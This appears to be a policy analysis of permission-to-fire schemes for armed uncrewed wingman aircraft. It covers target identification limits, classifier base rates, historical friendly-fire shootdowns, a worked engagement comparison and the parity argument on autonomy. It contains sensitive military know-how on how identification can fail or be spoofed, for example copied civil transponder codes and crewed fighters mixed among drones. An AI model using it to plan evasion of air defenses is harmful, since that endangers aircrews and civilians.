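An object in a permitted class may still be friendly. Iran flies American-built F-14s, and both Russia and Ukraine fly Su-27s, so an aircraft's type can be poor evidence of its side. The wingman also needs a rule for deciding whether the object is hostile. That rule can be simple for cruise missiles, because a missile heading for a friendly base almost certainly belongs to the enemy.

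If a wingman may fire only at emitting radars, an enemy pilot can become exempt from attack by the wingman by switching the radar off, but then has to fly without it. That may be enough for a commander who mainly wants to stop enemy fighters from using their radars.

Engineers have to define a target class like "missile" as a set of tests that software can run on measurements, such as speed, angle of descent and strength of radar echo. The software then treats anything that passes the tests as a missile. If the tests are broad enough to catch every kind of missile, some aircraft will pass too.

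### Excluding crewed aircraft

Many proposals would let software choose targets only among objects with nobody aboard. Since 2021 the ICRC has urged states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, although a crewed fighter might count as an object under that wording. A wingman that correctly attacks a missile or a drone kills nobody aboard it. Waiting for a pilot is also riskiest with these targets, because they can arrive by the dozen.

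The restriction excludes as targets the aircraft that launch the missiles. If a bomber carries 12 cruise missiles and the defenders fire two AIM-120s at each target, they need two AIM-120s to attack the bomber before it launches, but 24 to attack its missiles afterwards. An enemy who learned of the restriction could also fly crewed fighters among its drones, so that wingmen would have to ask before firing at the fighters. A commander could limit these drawbacks by authorizing wingmen in advance to fire at uncrewed targets and requiring a pilot's consent for each shot at a crewed one.

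That division depends on telling crewed targets from uncrewed ones, and nobody can see from 60 kilometres away whether a cockpit is empty. Uncrewed wingmen are jets that fly at fighter speeds. The US Air Force has also converted retired F-16s into target drones, so even knowing the exact aircraft type may not settle whether a pilot is aboard. The restriction works best for objects that resemble no crewed aircraft, such as ballistic missiles or very small propeller drones. A cruise missile is harder to distinguish because its speed and height can match a fighter's.

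### Ways to identify an aircraft nobody can see

The most direct method is a coded radio challenge and reply, known as identification friend or foe (IFF). *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, a review by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), describes Mode 5, a military version that encrypts these messages. Just before firing, a shooter can send a "lethal interrogation", which is designed to draw a reply even from an aircraft whose transponder (the device that answers) is in standby.

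A valid encrypted reply from a military transponder is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply proves little. The transponder may have failed, the aircraft's crew may have loaded the wrong code, or the shooter's equipment may be broken. Airliners never give this reply because they don't carry the equipment. Suppose 200 friendly military aircraft and five enemies are flying, and 2 percent of the friendly ones fail to answer. Four friendly aircraft and five enemies are silent, so a shooter who took silence as proof of hostility would be wrong nearly half the time.

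The reply also has to reach the person or software about to fire. In a joint test in June 2013, DOT&E found that the Patriot and Aegis air defense systems could not fully use lethal interrogation. Some command systems could not pass Mode 5 identifications over Link 16, the main American tactical data link, because the services had not installed the same message standard. The Aegis equipment could not join the test at first because the official instructions for starting its interrogator were wrong.

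The military encrypts its identification replies because an enemy who could fake a valid one would be safe from attack. Civil transponder codes are not encrypted, so a bomber can broadcast an airliner's. People can also mark an enemy as friendly by mistake, as a controller did with the incoming target in a June 2017 missile defense test. The error made the interceptor destroy itself, according to CSIS's *Sailor Error Responsible for Failed Intercept Test*.

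Radar echoes contain clues to an aircraft's type. The turning blades of a jet engine make the echo vary at a regular rate. A fan with 30 blades turning 100 times a second, for example, adds a pattern that repeats 3,000 times a second. A radar that transmits over a wide band of frequencies can also measure how strongly each part of an aircraft reflects along the line of sight. The shortest length it can distinguish along that line equals the speed of light divided by twice the bandwidth, so a bandwidth of 300 megahertz gives half a metre, or about 30 slices along a 15-metre fighter.

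Both radar methods depend on the viewing angle. The first works best when the radar has a line of sight into the engine, but designers of stealthy aircraft curve the intake to hide the fan. The second gives a different pattern when the target turns or carries different weapons. Several aircraft types may share one engine, and a small decoy can imitate the echo of a much larger aircraft.

A receiver can instead detect the target's own radar and compare the signal with a library of known types. This does not reveal the wingman's presence, but it fails if the enemy keeps the radar off, uses a mode reserved for wartime, or carries a transmitter that imitates something else. The receiver also measures direction much better than distance. An error of one degree is 1.7 kilometres at a range of 100 kilometres, so software could attribute a fighter's signal to a nearby airliner.

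Infrared sensors detect an aircraft's heat against the cold sky. They transmit nothing and can find stealthy aircraft that radar misses, but clouds block them and flares can confuse them. At long range they show little detail. If each pixel covers 0.1 milliradians, it spans 6 metres at a distance of 60 kilometres, so a fighter with a 10-metre wingspan seen head-on is less than two pixels wide. An airliner with a 35-metre wingspan would be about six pixels wide. If the team knows the distance, the image may therefore help rule out a large aircraft long before it is detailed enough to show the aircraft's type.

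Controllers also consider where an aircraft came from and how it behaves. A jet that took off from an enemy fighter base and is flying low and fast towards a tanker looks hostile. But some airfields serve both fighters and airliners, a damaged friendly jet may come home off its planned route, and an enemy can deliberately follow an airline route. Controllers know an aircraft's origin only if someone has tracked it continuously since takeoff.

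Computers combine these kinds of evidence in a process engineers call fusion. Fusion can use the strength of one method to correct the weakness of another, but it can also attach good evidence to the wrong track or count the same evidence twice. If one aircraft labels a track hostile and a second copies the label, a third may treat the two reports as independent confirmation.

### What trained classifiers can do so far

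Machine-learning classifiers, which learn from labelled examples how to sort new ones, could weigh all this evidence faster than a person. They have scored about 99 percent on MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of ground vehicles. But the collection's training and test images mostly show the same vehicles in the same surroundings, so a classifier can get some of its score by recognising the background, as the husky classifier did by detecting snow.

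In April 2026 the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew the X-62A, an F-16 modified to test autonomy, with an infrared search pod. AI agents used live infrared data to direct the jet to intercept an airborne target, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* reports, citing Lockheed Martin figures, that the X-62A completed 27 intercepts of a crewed T-38 trainer in eight flights.

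These flights show that software can steer towards a real aircraft using live sensor data. The CCA missile tests, which used simulated targets, did not show this. Kohler does not say that the software had to identify the T-38. If it only had to intercept whatever warm object it found, it could succeed every time without being able to tell a trainer from an airliner. The next upgrade will let the school add a radar, and researchers could then test whether software correctly combines data from two sensors.

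The Air Force and its contractors appear to have published no error rates for aircraft identification by CCA software. Classifiers will probably keep getting better at using the available evidence, given how quickly AI has improved in 2025 and 2026. But better software cannot supply a signal that the sensor never received, and an air force has few examples of how enemy aircraft behave in wartime to train them on. Designers must also decide how a classifier should handle unfamiliar aircraft. One trained on ten aircraft types may assign an eleventh to one of the ten unless it has a "none of these" option.

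### When most contacts are harmless

Even an accurate classifier can be wrong about many of the aircraft it flags as hostile. Suppose one flags 98 percent of hostile aircraft and 1 percent of all others. If half of 10,000 contacts are hostile, it flags 4,900 of the 5,000 hostile aircraft and 50 of the 5,000 others, so about 99 percent of the aircraft it flags are hostile.

Now suppose only 2 percent of the contacts are hostile. The classifier flags 196 of the 200 enemies, but also 98 of the 9,800 others. Only two flags in three are right, although the classifier is exactly as good as before. If *p* is the share of contacts that are hostile, the share of flags that are right is:

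0.98*p* ÷ (0.98*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*))

| Share of contacts that are hostile | Enemies flagged per 10,000 contacts | Others flagged per 10,000 contacts | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,900 | 50 | 99% |
| 10% | 980 | 90 | 92% |
| 2% | 196 | 98 | 67% |
| 0.1% | About 10 | About 100 | 9% |

In real wars, friendly aircraft can outnumber enemy targets by far more than this. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of Pentagon advisers, reviewed how Patriot batteries performed in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles over 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The panel summarised this as 4,000 friendly aircraft for each enemy missile. If the illustrative classifier had judged each aircraft and missile once at that ratio, about 2 percent of those it flagged as hostile would have been enemy missiles. To raise that share to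 99 percent, it could wrongly flag only about one friendly aircraft in 400,000.

The Patriot system's false alarm rate was evidently well below 1 percent, because a 1 percent rate would have labelled about 410 friendly aircraft as missiles. But the Defense Science Board estimated that the roughly 60 deployed Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error could cause a shootdown.

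A second identification method can make a hostile identification more reliable. When 2 percent of contacts are hostile, the odds that a given contact is hostile start at 1 to 49. The classifier flags enemies 98 times as often as others, so a flag raises the odds to 2 to 1. Suppose a second method flags 90 percent of enemies and 5 percent of others, so it flags enemies 18 times as often. If it also flags the contact, the odds rise to 36 to 1, and the identification is right 97 percent of the time. However, a wingman that required both flags would recognise only 88 percent of enemies. These figures assume that the two methods err independently, so they do not hold if both make the same mistake for the same reason.

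A commander can also make the classifier's "hostile" labels more reliable by keeping other aircraft out of the zone. If planners moved enough friendly and civilian traffic to raise the hostile share of contacts from 2 to 50 percent, the share of "hostile" labels that are correct would rise from 67 to 99 percent with no change to the software. Pilots who train in exercises where half the contacts are enemies will learn to trust the label more than they should in a crowded sky, which would add to their automation bias.

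### What failed in six shootdowns

| Year | Who fired | What the missile hit | What the shooters believed it was | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | The cruiser USS Vincennes | Iran Air Flight 655 | An F-14 fighter | 290 |
| 1994 | Two US F-15s | Two US Army Black Hawk helicopters | Iraqi Hind helicopters | 26 |
| 2003 | A US Patriot battery | A British Tornado jet | An anti-radiation missile | 2 |
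| 2003 | A US Patriot battery | A US Navy F/A-18 | An Iraqi missile | 1 |
| 2020 | An Iranian air defense unit | Flight PS752, a Ukrainian airliner | A cruise missile | 176 |
| 2024 | The cruiser USS Gettysburg | A US Navy F/A-18 | An anti-ship cruise missile | 0 |

In four of the six cases, the shooters mistook an aircraft for a missile. A rule limiting fire to missiles would have permitted all four shots. The Patriot batteries of 2003 operated under nearly that rule. According to the Defense Science Board, they had no assigned role against aircraft, only against ballistic missiles and, in self-defense, against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. They still killed three airmen because they misidentified the aircraft as missiles.

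A human decided to fire in at least five of the six cases, but people and equipment contributed differently to each mistake.

The Vincennes's sensors largely worked, but the crew misread them. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that also served military aircraft. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, an operator picked up a military IFF signal from an aircraft on the ground there and wrongly attributed it to the airliner. The ship also received the airliner's civil code, but the officer in charge of air defense knew that Iranian military aircraft transmitted both. He had a sailor check the flight schedule. The sailor was working in a dark room, had to allow for a time-zone difference and a late departure, and found no matching flight.

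Crew members also concluded that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry found the aircraft was climbing and had stayed within its air corridor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the captain thought he needed clear evidence that the aircraft had not come to join the fight, and never received it. Under weapons tight, he would have needed proof that the aircraft was hostile before firing.

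The 1994 shootdown shows that seeing a target doesn't guarantee a correct identification. Two F-15s were patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq when they detected the Black Hawks. The helicopters were using the wrong code for the zone in one IFF mode, and the fighters' challenges in the encrypted mode also failed, for reasons that the US Air Force's accident board could not fully establish. The pilots then flew past for a visual check and mistook the helicopters for Iraqi Hinds. The second pilot had not positively identified them but did not tell his leader. Controllers aboard a radar aircraft had been in contact with the Black Hawks earlier that morning but did not stop the attack. The F-15s fired two missiles, one of them an AIM-120.

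In the Tornado case, software made the first wrong identification. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) states that engineers had programmed the Patriot to recognise anti-radiation missiles from around the world using very broad criteria, which the Tornado met as it descended towards its base in Kuwait. The jet gave no IFF reply, probably because a power failure had disabled its transponder without warning the crew. The Patriot operators had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

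The battery was also cut off from the wider air picture because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It hadn't loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their skill at tracking aircraft, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

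The American and British inquiries emphasised different causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that U.S. Central Command blamed the misidentification on the jet's transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement. The British board accepted that the crew had followed the rules, but listed those rules among eight contributory factors.

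Less is public about why a Patriot hit the F/A-18 eleven days later. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, two batteries had told a command center that they had detected an Iraqi missile. The summary of the investigation did not explain their error. Batteries of the same design could easily share a fault, so the second report may have made the staff more confident without adding much evidence. The command center then ordered the battery that seemed to be under attack to prepare to launch. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the battery was in an automatic firing mode, so it launched once its launchers were ready, without a separate human decision to fire.

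Iran's civil aviation authority traced the PS752 shootdown to a setup error. A mobile missile unit near Tehran had moved, and its crew had not realigned the system with north. Its display was wrong by more than 100 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from the airport appeared to approach from a different direction. The operator tried to report the target, but the message did not get through, and he fired without the permission his orders required. Iran had attacked American bases hours earlier and expected retaliation, but had left the airport open. A Canadian government review found no evidence of premeditation, though it criticised Iran for disclosing too little.

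The Gettysburg's crew relied on equipment that had been failing for weeks. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the people on watch did not know that IFF was malfunctioning that night. The ship was also landing its own helicopter, so it had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before it fired. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the crew had labelled two returning F/A-18s "unknown" and believed all friendly aircraft had landed.

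The cruiser fired a missile at each of them. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit, and the second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy's short summary, lists only human causes, such as too little training with the rest of the carrier group. But The War Zone reports that the Navy has spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting faults in the Aegis system. The full investigation supports both explanations. It found that the captain was wrong to fire given all the information available to him, and that he could have understood and reduced the risk from the faulty equipment.

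### Losses in the war with Iran

On the night of March 1, 2026, American time, three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait during Iranian missile and drone attacks. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) states that Kuwaiti air defenses shot them down by mistake and that all six crew members survived. Press reports summarised in Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* attributed all three losses to a single Kuwaiti fighter. If those reports are right, a human pilot made the kind of identification error three times that a wingman's software might make.

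On December 4, 2026, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz and survived. Central Command's preliminary assessment attributed the crash to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). An unnamed US official confirmed that American forces had fired on the jet (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). The investigation is still under way, so it is too early to say whether the first error came from a sensor, a data link or a person.

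### Whether software would identify targets better

These cases give some support to the claim that machines could do better than crews. Simple software comparing successive heights would have shown that Flight 655 was climbing. A computer searching the timetable would not have missed the flight because of poor lighting. Software can also test equipment constantly. In the Iranian unit, it could have compared the unit's tracks with known airline routes and detected that they all appeared to be rotated by the same angle.

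The Patriot losses suggest the opposite. Patriot operated largely automatically, and the Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. The board also found that the military's IFF had performed "very poorly", a weakness already seen in training exercises. A system with better reasoning would still have received no reply from the Tornado's failed transponder. At best, it would have given less weight to the missing reply and waited for the jet to turn.

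A list of shootdowns is also a biased sample, because boards of inquiry examine cases where people fired wrongly but rarely cases where a pilot or operator doubted a hostile label and held fire. Replacing people with software might prevent some of the mistakes on the list but also eliminate an unknown number of correct decisions to hold fire.

A fair comparison would give experienced crews and software the same contacts, sensor data and time limits. Testers would have to report how many enemies each missed, how many other contacts each wrongly called hostile, and what share of all contacts were hostile. They would also need to include the conditions behind past errors, such as a silent transponder, a misaligned radar, an airliner running late and a friendly jet descending in an unusual way.

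Showing that a classifier has a low false alarm rate also takes many trials. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of no false alarms in *n* independent trials is (1 − *f*)^*n*^, which falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 3 ÷ *f*. Testers therefore need about 300 trials without a false alarm to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 percent. To show a rate below one in 400,000, as the 2003 example would require, they need about 1.2 million. The X-62A's 27 intercepts cannot count towards either total, because a false alarm rate must be measured on aircraft that the software should leave alone.

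Airliners and friendly jets are plentiful, so an air force could record them every day and check how often a classifier called one hostile, without giving it control of a weapon. Repeated looks at the same airliner would not count as independent trials, however. Peacetime flights also include few aircraft that are damaged, jammed or fleeing an attack, so testers would have to stage those cases. Measuring how often the classifier misses enemy aircraft would be harder, because testers have little access to the tactics enemy pilots would use in wartime.

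## One engagement compared under each scheme

Applying each one to the same engagement shows how the schemes differ. All figures are invented except those from a named source.

An F-22 pilot leads four wingmen, each carrying two missiles. That is twice as many wingmen as each pilot controlled in the Eglin training event that Hodges described. The wingmen detect eight aircraft 100 kilometres away, closing at 600 metres per second:

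- Fighters 1 to 4 are enemy jets. Controllers tracked them from an enemy base, and their radar signals match a known enemy type, so the software labels them hostile.
- Fighters 5 and 6 are also enemy jets, but their radars are off and nobody saw them take off. The software labels them unidentified.
- A friendly fighter is coming home with its radar off and a transponder that no longer gives the coded reply. The software labels it unidentified.
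- An airliner has left its route to avoid a storm. It broadcasts a civil code, which an enemy could copy, and matches no flight plan. The software labels it unidentified, although an infrared sensor shows that it is too wide to be a fighter.

This comparison uses the timings from the earlier 67-second budget. The software can launch 42 seconds after detection if it doesn't have to request permission. If it does, its requests reach the pilot at 40 seconds, and the pilot takes ten seconds to answer each one. The plan is for the wingmen to fire one missile at each target from a range of 60 kilometres, which they reach at 67 seconds. Jamming cuts the wingmen's link to the pilot and all controllers from 62 to 92 seconds.

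### What happens under each scheme

**Per-shot consent.** Eight requests arrive together, with the best-supported ones first. The pilot approves fighter 1 at 50 seconds and fighter 2 at 60. The link is down at 67 seconds, but the wingmen launch two missiles because each approval lasts 30 seconds and they have not lost either track. They hold fire on the other six aircraft.

When the link returns, the gap is 45 kilometres. The software sends new requests because the old evidence is out of date. The pilot approves fighter 3 at 105 seconds, and the missile launches at 110. If the enemy fighters have similar missiles and also fired from 60 kilometres, their missiles reach the wingmen at about 113 seconds. The wingmen could turn away during the outage if the pilot had told them to beforehand, but they would lose most of their later shots.

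The friendly jet and the airliner are safe so far only because the pilot has not reached the requests to fire on them. The pilot would start reviewing the friendly jet's request at 125 seconds, when the jet is 25 kilometres away, and would have little evidence. A radio call about a damaged jet on its way home might save it.

Under the **veto** scheme, the same eight messages arrive, but each starts a 20-second countdown. The pilot checks fighters 1 and 2 and allows both shots. The link fails before the pilot finishes checking a third aircraft. At 67 seconds the wingmen fire at all eight, including the friendly jet and the airliner.

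A safer version would hold fire whenever the link was down. It would need a new countdown after the outage, so it would fire its first missile at 115 seconds, 48 seconds later than under per-shot consent, where the wingmen can act on approvals given before the jamming.

The software should also show targets to the pilot in opposite orders under the two schemes. Under consent, it should show the clearest targets first, because the wingmen won't fire at any the pilot doesn't reach. Under a veto, the wingmen will fire at any target the pilot doesn't reach, so the software should show the most doubtful ones first.

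**Weapons tight with a class restriction.** The commander has authorized attacks on enemy fighter types that took off from an enemy base and whose radar signals match. The wingmen fire at fighters 1 to 4 at 67 seconds without asking for permission. They let fighters 5 and 6 through and do not fire at the friendly jet or the airliner.

The restriction to fighters makes no difference here, because neither of the two innocent aircraft meets the evidence requirement for a hostile label. A restriction to missiles or uncrewed aircraft would have prevented every shot, because all eight aircraft have people aboard.

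**Weapons free inside a timed zone.** A controller checked the zone 15 minutes ago, found no friendly or civilian aircraft in it and opened it for 20 minutes. The airliner was more than 200 kilometres away at the time. The wingmen test their identification equipment by challenging the F-22, which replies correctly, but this can't reveal a broken transponder on another jet. At 67 seconds, all eight aircraft are inside the zone, and the wingmen fire at all of them.

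**Layered permission.** The commander first sets a zone and a time limit and restricts targets to fighters. Within those limits, the wingmen may attack uncrewed targets without asking but need the pilot's consent for any ambiguous or crewed contact. The software excludes the airliner because of its size and sends the pilot seven requests. The pilot still has time for only two, so the result is almost the same as under per-shot consent. The main gain is that a hurried pilot can't approve a shot at the airliner by mistake.

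In the table, the time in brackets is when the wingmen could first have fired if the target had been in range.

| Scheme | First shot after detection | Shots during link loss | When a human last considered the target | Friendly jet | Airliner | Can permission be withdrawn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-shot consent | 67 s (55 s) | 2 | 17 and 7 seconds before launch | Not attacked unless the pilot later approves | Not attacked unless the pilot later approves | Until 62 s; unused approvals lapse after 30 seconds |
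| Veto | 67 s (60 s) | 8 | 17 and 7 seconds before launch for two targets; never for the other six | Fired at | Fired at | Until 62 s, one target at a time |
| Weapons tight, fighters only | 67 s (42 s) | 4 | Never | Spared | Spared | Until 62 s, then only when the order expires |
| Weapons free in a timed zone | 67 s (42 s) | 8 | Never | Fired at | Fired at | Until 62 s, then only when the zone closes |
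| Layered | 67 s (55 s) | 2 | 17 and 7 seconds before launch | Not attacked unless the pilot later approves | Spared by the class limit | As for consent; closing the zone also stops all shots |

Asking the pilot for permission to fire delays the third shot and every later one. It does not delay the first, because the wingmen have to wait for the range to close anyway.

### Which results depend on the numbers

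Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| The pilot replies in 5 seconds | Consent and the layered scheme launch four missiles at 67 s, as many as weapons tight. The veto scheme still fires at all eight aircraft. |
| Detection at 80 km | The first shot comes at 42 s under weapons tight and weapons free, 55 s under consent and the layered scheme, and 60 s under the veto scheme. |
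| The link is down from 30 to 60 s | No scheme fires during the outage. The first shot under consent and the layered scheme slips to 78 s. |
| The link never returns | Consent and the layered scheme end with two shots. The others do not change. |
| A missing coded reply is enough to label a fighter hostile | Weapons tight fires at all six enemies and the friendly jet. The class restriction now saves the airliner. |
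| The veto scheme proposes only targets labelled hostile | It fires at four enemies and spares both innocent aircraft. |
| Fighters 1 to 4 have no pilots, and the wingmen can tell | The layered scheme fires at all four without asking. The pilot can consider fighter 5 and the friendly jet before the link drops. |

The number of shots under the consent scheme depends heavily on how fast the pilot replies and when the link fails. Whether the two innocent aircraft survive depends more on how much evidence the software needs before it proposes or takes a shot. Changing that requirement can make the veto scheme as safe as weapons tight in this case, or make weapons tight more dangerous.

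The last row shows where layering helps most. If the wingmen can recognise many of the targets as drones or missiles, the pilot can spend the available time on the doubtful and crewed ones.

Weapons tight also looks good because the case assumes the software never labels an innocent aircraft hostile, which is optimistic when most contacts are harmless. The 30-second outage may be optimistic too, since *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026) advises the US military to assume poor or no connectivity in most future operations.

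### What war games and simulations assumed

Published war games about CCAs mostly concern what to buy and how to use it, and it can be hard to tell who was supposed to approve a shot. The most informative is a July 2023 game described in *The Need for Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Disruptive Air Warfare* (Gunzinger, Stutzriem and Sweetman, 2024). In this game for the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank, experts from the Air Force and industry planned air operations to defend Taiwan. Defense companies sponsor the institute (Defense One, 2024), which may make it more receptive to a large role for CCAs.

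One team planned to open its attack with 110 expendable CCAs, each carrying two missiles. Other drones would relay the CCAs' data to controllers aboard E-7A radar aircraft outside the contested airspace. The team called this "human-on-the-loop" supervision, a term usually used for a veto scheme. But Gunzinger and colleagues write that the CCAs would be cleared to attack after controllers had reviewed their sensor data, which is closer to consent. They do not specify whether one clearance could cover several targets. If each of the 220 missiles needed its own ten-second review, the reviews would take one controller about 37 minutes.

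The same team debated whether to let later CCAs "go autonomous" and stay in an area until they found a target or the enemy destroyed them. In its second phase, however, the team planned to send two larger CCAs with each crewed fighter and keep all the attacking aircraft within line of sight of one another, which would make their links harder to jam. Each of these CCAs would carry six missiles. At two missiles per target, one pilot would have six targets to approve, which would take a minute at ten seconds per reply.

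A second team concluded that command, autonomy and rules of engagement depend on one another. Some of its members thought keeping humans constantly involved would waste much of the aircraft's potential when an enemy could jam long-distance links. Others replied that most CCAs in a group needed only a reliable 50-mile (80-kilometre) radio link if one or two carried longer-range equipment. If they are right, better radios could reduce the need to delegate decisions to the aircraft.

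The game recorded what experts planned. It did not run the same battle under different firing rules, so it can't show which rule would have led to more friendly aircraft losses.

Planners were still cautious two years later. The Mitchell Institute (2026) reports that participants in a June 2025 game were "hopeful yet skeptical" that software for CCA missions would be mature enough to behave reliably. They were more confident giving the aircraft fairly simple tasks that supported the main attacks without being part of them. One team also limited its use of E-7s early in the war for fear of losing them. An air force that relied on E-7 operators to answer requests on behalf of busy pilots could therefore have too few operators available when the most targets appeared.

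CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?* analyses imaginary campaigns instead of a played game. In one, two F-35s each lead four CCAs, the same ratio as in the eight-aircraft case. For a different kind of mission, CSIS writes that humans will be "in the loop, encoding rules of engagement", but writing rules for software to apply later is pre-delegated authority. The two think tanks thus use "on the loop" for something close to consent and "in the loop" for something close to delegation, so readers need to check the procedure behind each label.

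Computer simulations of air combat can leave out permission to fire. In *Supervised Machine Learning for Effective Missile Launch* (2022), a software pilot decides whether to fire once the target is within a set percentage of the missile's range. If the missile could reach 80 kilometres and the setting were 75 percent, for example, the software could fire at 60 kilometres. The scenario consists of two opposing forces, so there are no airliners or other bystanders to avoid. Such a simulation can help find the best moment to shoot, but it implicitly assumes weapons free.

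Simulator trials could fill this gap. *Loyal Wingman Assessment* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2024) proposes having military pilots fly simulated missions beside autonomous wingmen and answer questionnaires about how natural and comfortable the teamwork feels. Researchers could run the same engagement under all five schemes in a similar simulator, but they should also count wrong shots, because a pilot may feel comfortable with a wingman that fires at the wrong aircraft.

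### Tightening and relaxing permission in flight

A commander can change the setting during a mission. Wingmen might need consent for every shot while crossing a busy area, then be allowed to attack cruise missiles without further consent once they reach the tanker they are guarding.

CSIS suggests preparing sets of missions that a pilot can quickly assign as the threat changes. In its example, a flight leader meets more enemies than expected and orders her CCAs to jam and harass them while the crewed jets pull back. Firing permissions could work the same way, with three or four prepared settings. But one tap would change the rules for four aircraft and eight missiles, so the commander should decide before takeoff how far the pilot may relax those rules.

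The settings should be easier to tighten than to relax, because the team may lose a shot or even a wingman if someone tightens them by mistake, but may shoot down an airliner if someone relaxes them by mistake. A sensible design would let the pilot or any controller tighten the settings at once, but let only the person with engagement authority relax them. A relaxed setting would lapse unless renewed, like a loose weapons control status. Tightening the settings would also cancel any approved shot not yet fired.

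Software could tighten the settings automatically when the link fails, the identification equipment fails a test or an unexpected aircraft enters the zone. It could also do so when the wingman's data is poor. DSIAC's *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen* recommends rating the combat readiness of a CCA's data so that commanders can quickly see how much risk they are taking. If that rating fell, for example because the library of enemy radar signals was out of date, the wingmen could go back to requesting permission before every shot.

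Jamming can also leave the wingmen in a team with different settings. Suppose the pilot orders the wingmen back to per-shot consent and only two of the four receive the message. If the wingmen can still reach one another by short-range radio, they can compare the times of their latest orders and all adopt the strictest setting any of them holds. A wingman with no radio contact has to rely on its own expiry time.

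The pilot in the eight-aircraft case could also relax the rules slightly without letting software choose targets. If fighters 1 to 4 are flying together, the pilot could mark all four as a group with a single reply at 50 seconds. The wingmen would then launch four missiles at 67 seconds, as they would under weapons tight, but the pilot would have looked at the group 17 seconds before launch. The pilot would also have time to consider one more contact before the link failed.

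### How a relaxed setting can become routine

Pilots will most want to relax the rules when they have too many requests to answer, which is also when they are least able to judge whether doing so is safe. Relaxing the rules immediately clears the queue and lets the wingmen fire on time, but the harm is rare and may not appear for months.

Suppose a relaxed setting causes a wrong shot once in 500 uses. A squadron that uses it 100 times has an 82 percent chance of seeing no wrong shot. Its pilots could honestly report that the setting works, and their commander might start the next mission with it already on. Planners might then assign six wingmen to each pilot instead of three, because the pilots no longer have to answer so many requests. After that, the squadron could not easily go back to per-shot consent, even if everyone agreed it should.

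This argument rests on incentives, and there is no public evidence that the problem has occurred with CCAs, which have not yet entered service. But an air force could already guard against it by starting every mission on the strict setting and requiring a reason each time someone relaxes it. After each flight, analysts could check how long the relaxed setting lasted and how many innocent aircraft met its conditions, including those at which no wingman fired. Counting these near misses would help them spot the danger much sooner than if they waited for a wingman to fire at the wrong aircraft.

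MIT Lincoln Laboratory is working with the Experimental Operations Unit to add an AI assistant called ARCADE to the unit's debriefings after CCA flights. If the wingmen recorded every change of permission, a tool like this could search hundreds of flights for settings that commanders meant to be temporary but pilots were leaving on.

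## Whether an armed uncrewed wingman differs morally from a fire-and-forget missile

For decades, air forces have let a machine make the last choice in an air attack, since an AIM-120's own seeker picks the object that it hits. Few people think that this makes it wrong to fire the missile. Some defenders of autonomous weapons conclude that it can't be wrong to let a wingman pick a target either, if a commander has set limits on what it may attack. (Figures in this section are illustrative unless they come from a named source.)

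### The parity argument

In a parity argument, someone defends one thing by showing that it does not differ in any important way from another that people already accept. For wingmen, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. It is permissible to launch a missile whose seeker makes the final choice of object.
2. A wingman acting under bounded permission differs from that missile only in degree.
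3. It is therefore permissible to send the wingman too.

MacIntosh (2021) comes close to this argument in *Fire and Forget*, writing that the difference between a weapon that hits seconds after someone decides to use it and one that hits hours, days or years later is "merely one of degree". The Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice* also finds the line between fire-and-forget munitions and autonomous weapons less clear than many people expect, since humans still design, program, position and arm both.

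In this short form, the argument fails because differences in degree can matter a great deal, as they do between a driver who has drunk one glass of wine and one who has drunk ten.

A stronger version starts with the conditions under which a pilot may launch the missile: the pilot has good grounds to attack what the missile will probably hit, the attack is worth the risk to everyone else, and somebody can answer for the result. A commander who sends out a wingman could meet the same conditions. How long the wingman flies, how much sky it searches and how often it fires would then matter only if they made one of the conditions harder to meet.

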